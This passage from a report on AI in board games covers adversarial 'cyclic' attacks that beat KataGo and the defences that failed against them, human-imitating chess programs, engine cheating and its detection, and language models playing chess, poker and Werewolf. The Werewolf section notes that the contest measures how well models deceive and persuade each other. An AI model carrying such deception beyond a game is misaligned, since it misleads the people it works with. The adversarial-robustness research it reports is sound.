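The table shows results against KataGo without the passing patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
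|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than any professional. A single move at 10 million visits takes over an hour on a good home computer. More search helps, but the last two rows come from only 50 games each, so either figure could be off by more than ten points.

These results set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. With alternating colours, perfect play would score at least 50 per cent, but KataGo at 4,096 visits scored under 3 per cent against the adversary. Ratings cannot represent these results because they form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary.

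The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still simulated KataGo's replies. A 3.5 per cent win rate implies an Elo gap of only 576 points, which would put the adversary at about professional level if it were an ordinary player.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were using 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt in the same way.

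### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are very strong, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the cyclic attack.

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more variants. The defence worked against the original adversary. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94 per cent of 2,000 games against it. But after the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent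 of its games against the same network playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks. A new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to its training, but another adversary then beat the May 2024 network even more often. The two adversaries were trained differently, so the higher win rate does not show that the later network was weaker.

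The December 2023 network also lost to a new attack, called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, after which KataGo needs to take one stone back. Positional superko forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's that had seemed lost survives. The attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, and the researchers estimate that this network needs only 64 visits to be superhuman. When KataGo searched more, the gift attack did worse than the cyclic attacks.

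The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new network. With at least 16 visits, each network usually beat all the adversaries it had been trained against, but the ninth adversary won more than half its games against the ninth network at 4,096 visits.

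They also trained a separate adversary that had not played against the intermediate networks. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence had made an attack that needed little compute harder. The defence had also weakened ordinary play somewhat, since the original, undefended KataGo beat the ninth network in 66 per cent of games with equal visits.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. A transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas KataGo and the other vulnerable programs had used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. The researchers estimate that the transformer reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original adversary, which had trained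 only against KataGo. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78 per cent to a version of the adversary with extra training.

| Program and attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network, cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 network, cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 network, gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
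| May 2024 network, cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer, cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. The adversary's extra training took about 400 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

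None of the three defences stopped new attacks, though all the later adversaries needed a large amount of computation. Blocking a known attack takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely, if someone found a way to produce the attacks with less computation.

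### KataGo since 2025

KataGo's developers have kept adding such positions. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of features can always defeat the network. According to an April 2025 note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, Go networks in general are also weak in positions with very large groups, especially networks with few layers.

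The main change since then is KataGo's move to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not mention cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a transformer alone will not remove the weakness, but KataGo's transformers have had far more training than theirs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that alternating transformer and convolutional layers greatly reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate, which had been 70 per cent. Nobody appears to have published an attack on KataGo's new networks, so it is unknown how well they would resist one.

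### Why the network misjudges rings

In a comment on the 2023 forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested an explanation for the weakness. The network may estimate a group's safety by passing counts of empty points from stone to neighbouring stone. This would work in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, but if the stones form a ring, a count could travel all the way round and include the same points twice, so the network would overestimate the group's room. The developer was over 70 per cent confident that some combination of local processing and scarce data caused the weakness.

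The transformer's failure counts against the first half of that explanation, at least as a complete account, and fits the second half better. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the example of a rule of thumb for false eyes. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it separately, which is usually possible when the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. On a ring, the stones on either side of the eye are also connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false can be real. This mistake makes a safe ring look lost, whereas the attack depends on a lost ring looking safe, but both involve applying a rule for ordinary groups where it does not hold.

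Such rings are rare in self-play and come in many varieties, differing in size, in how many eyes and empty points each group has, and in whether the ring is also fighting a group outside it. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, KataGo's developer argues that what the network learns about ordinary fights does not carry over well to rings, and that each adversary settles on one of the many remaining mistakes. People usually understand the idea after a few examples.

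Self-play may also preserve the mistake. If both players rate rings as safe, neither tends to attack one, and the network rarely trains on a game that would correct it. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to prevent this kind of gap. Both research teams suggest similar methods for Go, but neither has tested them.

The gift attack has a simpler explanation. The superko rule almost never affects the best move, and the same shape is harmless in most games. When KataGo's developer changed the superko setting in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings. A ring may be dozens of moves from capture, and until then the network misjudges it at the end of nearly every line of play.

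### Are these programs superhuman?

*Go has been un-solved*, which also circulated as *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argues that the strongest Go programs are probably not superhuman because strong human players can beat them. KataGo was not superhuman in early 2023 if the term requires a program to beat every person, however they play. The usual reply is that "superhuman" refers to a program's average strength, not its worst-case strength. Professionals had used KataGo for years without finding the weakness, which supports this reply.

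Any player would arguably lose to an opponent who had practised against a frozen copy of them for millions of moves. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that takes this into account. In it, a hypothetical all-knowing observer picks a few moments in a game when a reasonably skilled person, given no hints, chooses the program's move. If that person would consistently turn a loss into a win, the program is not "human robust". All the programs they tested fail, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. KataGo's losses are therefore not just the result of facing a well-prepared opponent.

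The best recent evidence on average strength is a three-game match in July 2026 between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½.

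In the second game he played ordinary Go rather than a cyclic attack, using a long, complicated opening sequence that left less of the board to fight over and then protecting his lead. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that the computer's estimate gave him a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the third game. Such estimates assume that both sides play like the program. Shin lost one of the three games from such a position, which suggests that KataGo is still clearly stronger than he is in an even game, though three games are too few to show by how much.

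## Human-like programs and the effect of engines on human players

Full-strength engines beat people so easily that they make poor practice opponents. Developers can handicap an engine until it loses as often as a club player, but it then makes mistakes that no club player would make. Programs that learn from human games are much more convincing opponents, and they can show how people of different strengths think.

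### Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

Keren (2026) explains in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* that Stockfish, at reduced strength, adds random amounts to the scores of slightly weaker moves, so it sometimes chooses one of them. This can lower its results to those of a 1500-rated player, but it makes mistakes in different places than a person would. People tend to go wrong in complicated positions and rarely miss an obvious recapture. The engine's random errors don't follow this pattern, so it may find a combination that few masters would see and then give away a knight.

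Random errors also make an engine worse at predicting human moves. Suppose an engine picks the same move as a person 40 per cent of the time, and a programmer replaces a fifth of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random. With 34 alternatives in each position, a replacement matches the person's move less than 2 per cent of the time, so the overall match falls to about 32 per cent. Stockfish's method reduces the match by less because it favours moves that are nearly as good, but it uses no information about which mistakes people make.

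Another common way to weaken an engine is to limit its search depth. This makes Stockfish play worse, but it does not make its moves more typical of weak players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested versions of Stockfish limited to between 1 and 15 plies. These matched the human move in 33 to 41 per cent of positions, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The 15-ply version was among the best predictors at almost every skill level, although it played far better than the people whose moves it was predicting.

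### Maia: predicting the human move

Maia uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but learns from human games instead of self-play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The network takes the position and the previous 12 plies as input, and learns to give a high probability to the move the person played.

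Maia plays without search. Even a search of 10 simulations lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, because search pushed it towards better moves than people had played.

The researchers tested each version on about 500,000 positions from each band. They left out the first 10 plies, which many players have memorized, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. The table shows the band in which each program was most accurate.

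| Program | Best band | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 ply | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 15 plies | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on the 1500 band | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia predicted moves most accurately for players near the level it had trained on. It also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did. No program could predict every move, since two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

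### One model for every level

The original Maia's nine separate networks can give inconsistent predictions. For example, they may predict that players rated 1200 will find a move, players rated 1300 will miss it, and players rated 1400 will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In 27 per cent of sampled positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1 per cent for the original Maia. Its average accuracy on the researchers' test was 53.3 per cent, while the best single version of Maia scored 51.4 per cent.

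Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position, expecting earlier moves to matter little. Later results suggest they were wrong. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which reads the whole game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads text. Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, takes as input the seven previous positions as well as the current one. The table compares the programs on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

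| Program | Parameters | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest band | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version (2026) | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version (2026) | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-2's lead over Maia is smaller here than in its own test, perhaps because it trained on slower games. Maia-3 benefits from the earlier positions and also from its design, a network similar to the one that strengthened Leela. Its smallest version nearly matches Allie with a seventieth of the parameters.

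Otter adds the time left on the clock to its inputs. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports an accuracy of 55.2 per cent on somewhat slower games, so the figure is not comparable with those in the table. Adding the last 20 moves improved accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding the clock and time limit improved it by another 2.4. These gains may be partly due to a weak starting point, because without either addition Otter would score about 47.6 per cent, well below what Maia-2 achieved on its own test with only the current position.

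### Thinking time, resignation and calibration

Allie also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1 per cent of those where the player continued.

A program is calibrated to a rating if it scores about 50 per cent against people with that rating. Predicting moves well does not guarantee this. A program could predict 90 per cent of a grandmaster's moves and still lose every game because of its blunders on the rest.

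Zhang and colleagues tested the programs' calibration in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated from the results how strongly each program had played against each band. The calibration error is the difference between this strength and the opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average error | Largest error | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
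|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest band | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search varying with thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The programs without search were far too weak against strong players. Allie without search scored only 11 per cent against opponents rated above 2400. Its last version searches more in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer, but averages 50 simulations, the same number as a fixed search. This made it about 200 points stronger against 2500-rated players than the fixed search did. Search hardly changed the share of moves Allie predicted correctly, so it probably helped by preventing a small number of serious blunders.

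The people who played Allie knew it was a program. Several complained that it blundered late in the game or thought for a long time when only one move made sense. A fairer test of whether it seems human would hide its identity, as Cicero's developers did in Diplomacy. Bargaining in that game also requires a program to play as people expect.

### Where imitation fails at the top

Strong players avoid many natural-looking moves because they have calculated that these moves lose. A network without search can miss that the moves lose, and it has few games by such players to learn from. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that declared engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules produced 76 to 98 per cent of the raw data from players rated above 3000. A program trained on this data without filtering would learn mostly from machines.

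Carlson's program, Matilda, takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish evaluate them, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by verified human players rated above 3000, it raised the accuracy of predicting their moves from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. For players rated below 2800, it made almost no difference. The improvement was especially large when Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

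Undetected cheating could produce the same pattern, since Stockfish's evaluations would help predict a cheater's moves. But predictions improved for 91 per cent of the 105 players in the top group, so a few cheaters cannot explain the result. Carlson tested only how well Matilda predicts moves, so it is unknown whether Matilda would be calibrated in games against such players.

### What professional Go players gained

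Engines changed Go much more suddenly than chess. Before AlphaGo, professionals had no program as strong as themselves to study, and within about two years of it anyone could download a superhuman one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used this change to measure the effect of engines on human play, examining more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each position, a Go engine estimated the player's chance of winning after the player's move and after the engine's own choice. If the estimates were 52 and 55 per cent, for example, the player's move was rated three percentage points worse than the engine's.

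Professional players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged professionals to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe two studies. In the first, the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above its earlier level. Younger players gained more. The second compared professionals who had access to the new engines with players doing military service in the Korean army, who had no access. The soldiers did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that engines caused the improvement.

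It is harder to tell whether the players understood the game better or had memorised the engines' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as an engine, and copying could explain that rise. Shin and colleagues' measures cannot rule out copying, because a move copied from an engine can be new to human play and will also score well when a similar engine judges it.

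### Slower change in chess

Bilalić and colleagues looked for similar effects in chess. They used Stockfish to judge 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021 involving the 20 highest-rated players of each year, the 20 best juniors and the 20 best players over 65. The quality of play mostly rose steadily. The juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong chess programs and the internet became widely available, but the neural engines of the late 2010s had no clear effect on the best players.

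The accuracy of the top 20 players had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best engine available. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because accuracy would also correlate with anything else that rose over the period. More informative evidence comes from the 1980s, when West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who could not.

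The study may also have missed the main benefit of engines. Players use them heavily to prepare openings, but Bilalić and colleagues left out the first 10 moves of each game because top players know them so well. The evidence that neural engines changed chess openings is mostly anecdotal, such as Magnus Carlsen's remark in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player. Chess players could also study with superhuman engines from the mid-2000s, so there was less to learn from neural engines in chess than in Go.

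Young players now improve faster than they used to. In 1958 Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster up to that time, at 15 years and 6 months, and his record stood until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Engines probably contributed, but so did online opponents and game databases.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested directly whether top players can learn new ideas from a program. They extracted the ideas from AlphaZero in four steps:

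1. In a chosen position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line that it rejected.
2. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, that made the weighted sum *v* · *z* at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. These weights represent a concept that may explain the choice.
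3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. They discarded another 27.1 per cent of the remainder because the concepts were not distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

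In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its final square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats it to that same square. The pawn advance weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop.

Since the puzzles in the final test were new, the grandmasters could not have succeeded by memorising solutions. However, no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Programs that put their reasons into words, such as Bhaskar and colleagues' Queen, may make this kind of teaching easier.

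The evidence that engines deepen players' skill is therefore strongest in unfamiliar positions. The steady improvement in chess play after move 10 also supports the claim that engines deepen skill, although top players often prepare beyond that move. Memorisation clearly matters too, as in the faultless draw at the 2025 World Othello Championship, and it probably accounts for more of the improvement in openings than later in the game.

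### Human and engine teams

For some years, a person and an engine together were stronger than either alone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. The teams they beat included grandmasters with computers, so skill at directing the programs apparently mattered more than skill at chess.

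A human partner strengthens an engine only if their good corrections outweigh their bad ones. Suppose an engine makes 50 mistakes in 10,000 moves, and its partner corrects half of them but also replaces 1 per cent of its good moves with mistakes. The partner removes 25 mistakes and adds about 100. As engines improve, they leave fewer mistakes to correct, so the partner has to be more selective about overruling them.

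There is no agreed date for when people stopped being able to improve on chess engines' play. Correspondence players are still allowed to use engines and have days to consider each move, but almost all top-level correspondence games are now drawn, so any human contribution rarely affects the result. A person can still help in positions that a program consistently misjudges, such as those created by the cyclic attack on Go engines.

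### Cheating with engines

Engine help is cheating when the rules forbid it. Detectors compare a player's moves with an engine's choices, but simple agreement is misleading because even weak players often choose the engine's move, especially when it is an obvious recapture, and strong players do so more often. Better methods estimate how often an honest player of the same rating would find the best move in the same positions. Models such as Maia can supply this estimate, and a model of the player's own past games can show whether their style has suddenly changed.

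The share of accusations that are wrong depends on how common cheating is as well as on the detector. A detector might catch 80 per cent of cheaters and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of honest players. If 1 per cent of 100,000 players cheat, it flags 800 cheaters and 99 honest players. If only 0.1 per cent cheat, it flags 80 cheaters and about 100 honest players, so most of the accusations are false. Chess.com, the largest chess site, keeps the details of its methods private, so outsiders cannot easily check its real error rate.

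It is also unclear how many players cheat. Keren reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, including those of a few grandmasters. That is about one for every 2,000 of its roughly 200 million members. The share of active players who cheat could be higher, because many members seldom play and some cheaters escape detection. It could be lower, because one person can open several accounts and not every violation involves an engine.

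Occasional cheating is especially hard to detect. Keren measured how much it helps by running games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, with a full-strength copy supplying a few of White's moves. Each result is an average over a million games.

| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Up to five moves at random moments | 58.5% |
| One move at a well-chosen moment | 70.5% |
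| Two moves at well-chosen moments | 82.2% |

By the Elo formula, one well-timed move was worth about 140 rating points and two about 255. One or two excellent moves in a game would be hard to detect statistically. The gains may be different in games between people, whose mistakes are less random than a weakened engine's.

### Popularity

People have kept playing despite cheating and defeat by machines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put the number of online chess games in 2019 at more than a billion, and Lichess alone now adds about 100 million a month. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls superhuman programs a boon to Go because Lee Sedol's defeat drew public attention to the game and engines became good teaching tools. Engines do not explain all of the growth of chess, which also gained players during the pandemic and after the television series *The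 Queen's Gambit*.

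## Language models at chess and other table games

A language model predicts how a text continues, and people have written down millions of chess games as text. After "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4.", for example, the most common continuation is Ba4, which retreats the attacked bishop. A model trained on enough game records can play an opening this way. But most games eventually reach a position that was not in the model's training text, where it can no longer rely on memory of earlier games alone.

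### Reconstructing the board

An engine stores the board and generates the legal moves, so it never plays an illegal one. A language model has to reconstruct the board from text. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an endgame with Black to move, in which the model receives the position as 8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8. Each group is one row of the board, starting from the top, and the digits count empty squares. "1p3r2" puts a black pawn on b5 and a black rook on f5, and "5k1K" puts the black king on f3 and the white king on h3. A model that decodes this correctly can find the checkmate, which is rook to h5. If it miscounts by a square, it may choose a bad or illegal move.

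Language models make more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose an illegal move in 75 per cent of test positions, GPT-4o in 41 per cent and GPT-5 in 34 per cent. All three did worst in the positions least like those in their training data. In the games Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues studied, weak models made only 10 to 20 per cent of their invalid moves in the first half of the game. A common error was to leave the king in check.

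Small models trained only on game records can learn to keep track of the board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could work out what was on each square from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which shows that it was using this internal board. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar representation in a small model trained on chess games. Each model was trained on a single game, so the results do not show how well a general-purpose model tracks a game.

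### The GPT-3.5 model that could play

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of answering in a chat. When people gave it an unfinished game record, it played like a club player. According to *Debunking the Chessboard*, which tested GPT models in hundreds of games, claims about their chess had ranged from beating 99 per cent of players to making lots of illegal moves.

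Both kinds of claim had some basis, because closely related models differed enormously. The online leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct a rating of 1643, and 99.6 per cent of its moves were legal at the first attempt. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo has a rating of −500, and 48 per cent of its moves were legal. The scale has no minimum, and a program that plays random legal moves is rated 400. The instruct model may have done better because continuing a game record was close to what it had learned in training. OpenAI did not release its weights, so outsiders could not check whether it represented the board internally.

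GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the leaderboard's highest-rated model that answers without first writing out its reasoning. Most recent models can reason at length before they answer, and *LLM Chess* (2025) found a clear gap in chess performance between models that do and those that do not.

### Game Arena

In August 2025 Google launched Game Arena, a platform on its data-science site Kaggle where language models play each other. Google's announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, argues that games remain useful as tests because they get harder as the opponents improve. It also concedes that the chess engine Stockfish would beat all the models.

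The platform opened with a three-day knockout tournament for eight models. All four first-round matches ended 4–0 (PedroPinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*). OpenAI's o3 then beat xAI's Grok 4 easily in the final, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini 3½–½ for third place, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. These estimates are better evidence than the knockout because they rest on more than 40 games per pairing.

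Game Arena's harness gives a model the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it reports only that the move was illegal and prompts the model again. A model that fails four times in a row loses the game. The best models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five.

In February 2026, Game Arena added Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and two-player poker (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The table shows results that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published in September 2026 for models available in February. The chess and Werewolf columns give Elo ratings with the lowest-rated model set at zero, so they cannot be compared with human ratings. The poker column is in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

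| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −152 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +55 | 124 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +297 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +466 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +271 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −192 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +176 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +128 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
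| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −100 | – |

Skill at one game was a poor predictor of skill at another. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked near the bottom at chess but made a profit at poker.

In chess, the models were about even after the opening, and some pulled ahead in the middlegame. When they could choose the opening, they nearly always played the Sicilian Defence. The organisers therefore ran a second contest that started from 20 popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

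### Poker and Werewolf

Each pair of models played 20,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. They played every deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, which removed much of the luck. The models could adapt to each other because the harness showed them both players' cards after each hand and kept the history for up to 100 hands.

GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record at poker against every opponent. GPT-5 mini lost 949 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. It raised with 98 per cent of its hands when it acted first, then played them badly. Gemini 3 Pro was too cautious. It raised with only 53 per cent of its hands in the same position, and folded 44 per cent of the time when its opponent raised first.

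A model can make a large profit mainly by beating weak opponents. Grok 4 finished third overall but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and it won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Nobody calculated the models' exploitability, and the contest included no people or poker engines, so its results do not show how GPT-5.2 would do against a professional or Libratus.

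Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose a player to eliminate, a doctor protects one player, and a seer learns one player's role. Each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win if they expel both werewolves, and the werewolves win if there are ever as many of them as villagers.

Under the usual rules, the villagers had an easy strategy. The seer announced their role at once, and the doctor protected the seer every night. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles, the villagers won 73 per cent of 500 games. The organisers stopped the doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row and made a few other changes, which reduced the villagers' win rate to 57 per cent.

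The eight models in the contest played 31,472 games. Their ratings span only 151 points, compared with 1,325 in chess, partly because each result depends on seven other players as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the seer, perhaps because they could not share what they knew without attracting suspicion. The contest measures how well models deceive and persuade each other, and they may do very differently with people.

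### Why chess ratings disagree

Two papers from 2026 give very different impressions of how well language models play chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program trained to imitate players rated around 1100, and a few did worse than a program that chose moves at random. Three months after that paper appeared at a conference, Bhaskar and colleagues rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, the level of a strong club player.

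The main reason is that they tested different models. ChessArena tested models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Lichess-scale leaderboard includes both generations and Maia-1100. The words in brackets are settings for how long a model reasons.

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
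| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 | Fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
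| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 223–468 | 48 |

By these ratings, o3 would score about 16 per cent against Maia-1100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 96 per cent. ChessArena's result was therefore accurate for its models but out of date by the time of the conference. Liu and colleagues put Maia-1100's strength on Lichess at about 1600, above the 1100 in its name, perhaps because a program that plays the most common human move avoids many of the blunders that individual players make.

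Results also depend on the harness. ChessArena gave most models a list of legal moves but limited their reasoning to 16,384 tokens, or word fragments, per answer. Bhaskar and colleagues let the models reason at length, which often cost more than $15 a game for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at its high setting and 623 at medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated below the random mover there, although it came third in the Game Arena exhibition. About 7 per cent of its moves were illegal at the first attempt, or nearly three in a 40-move game, and the leaderboard allows fewer retries than Game Arena.

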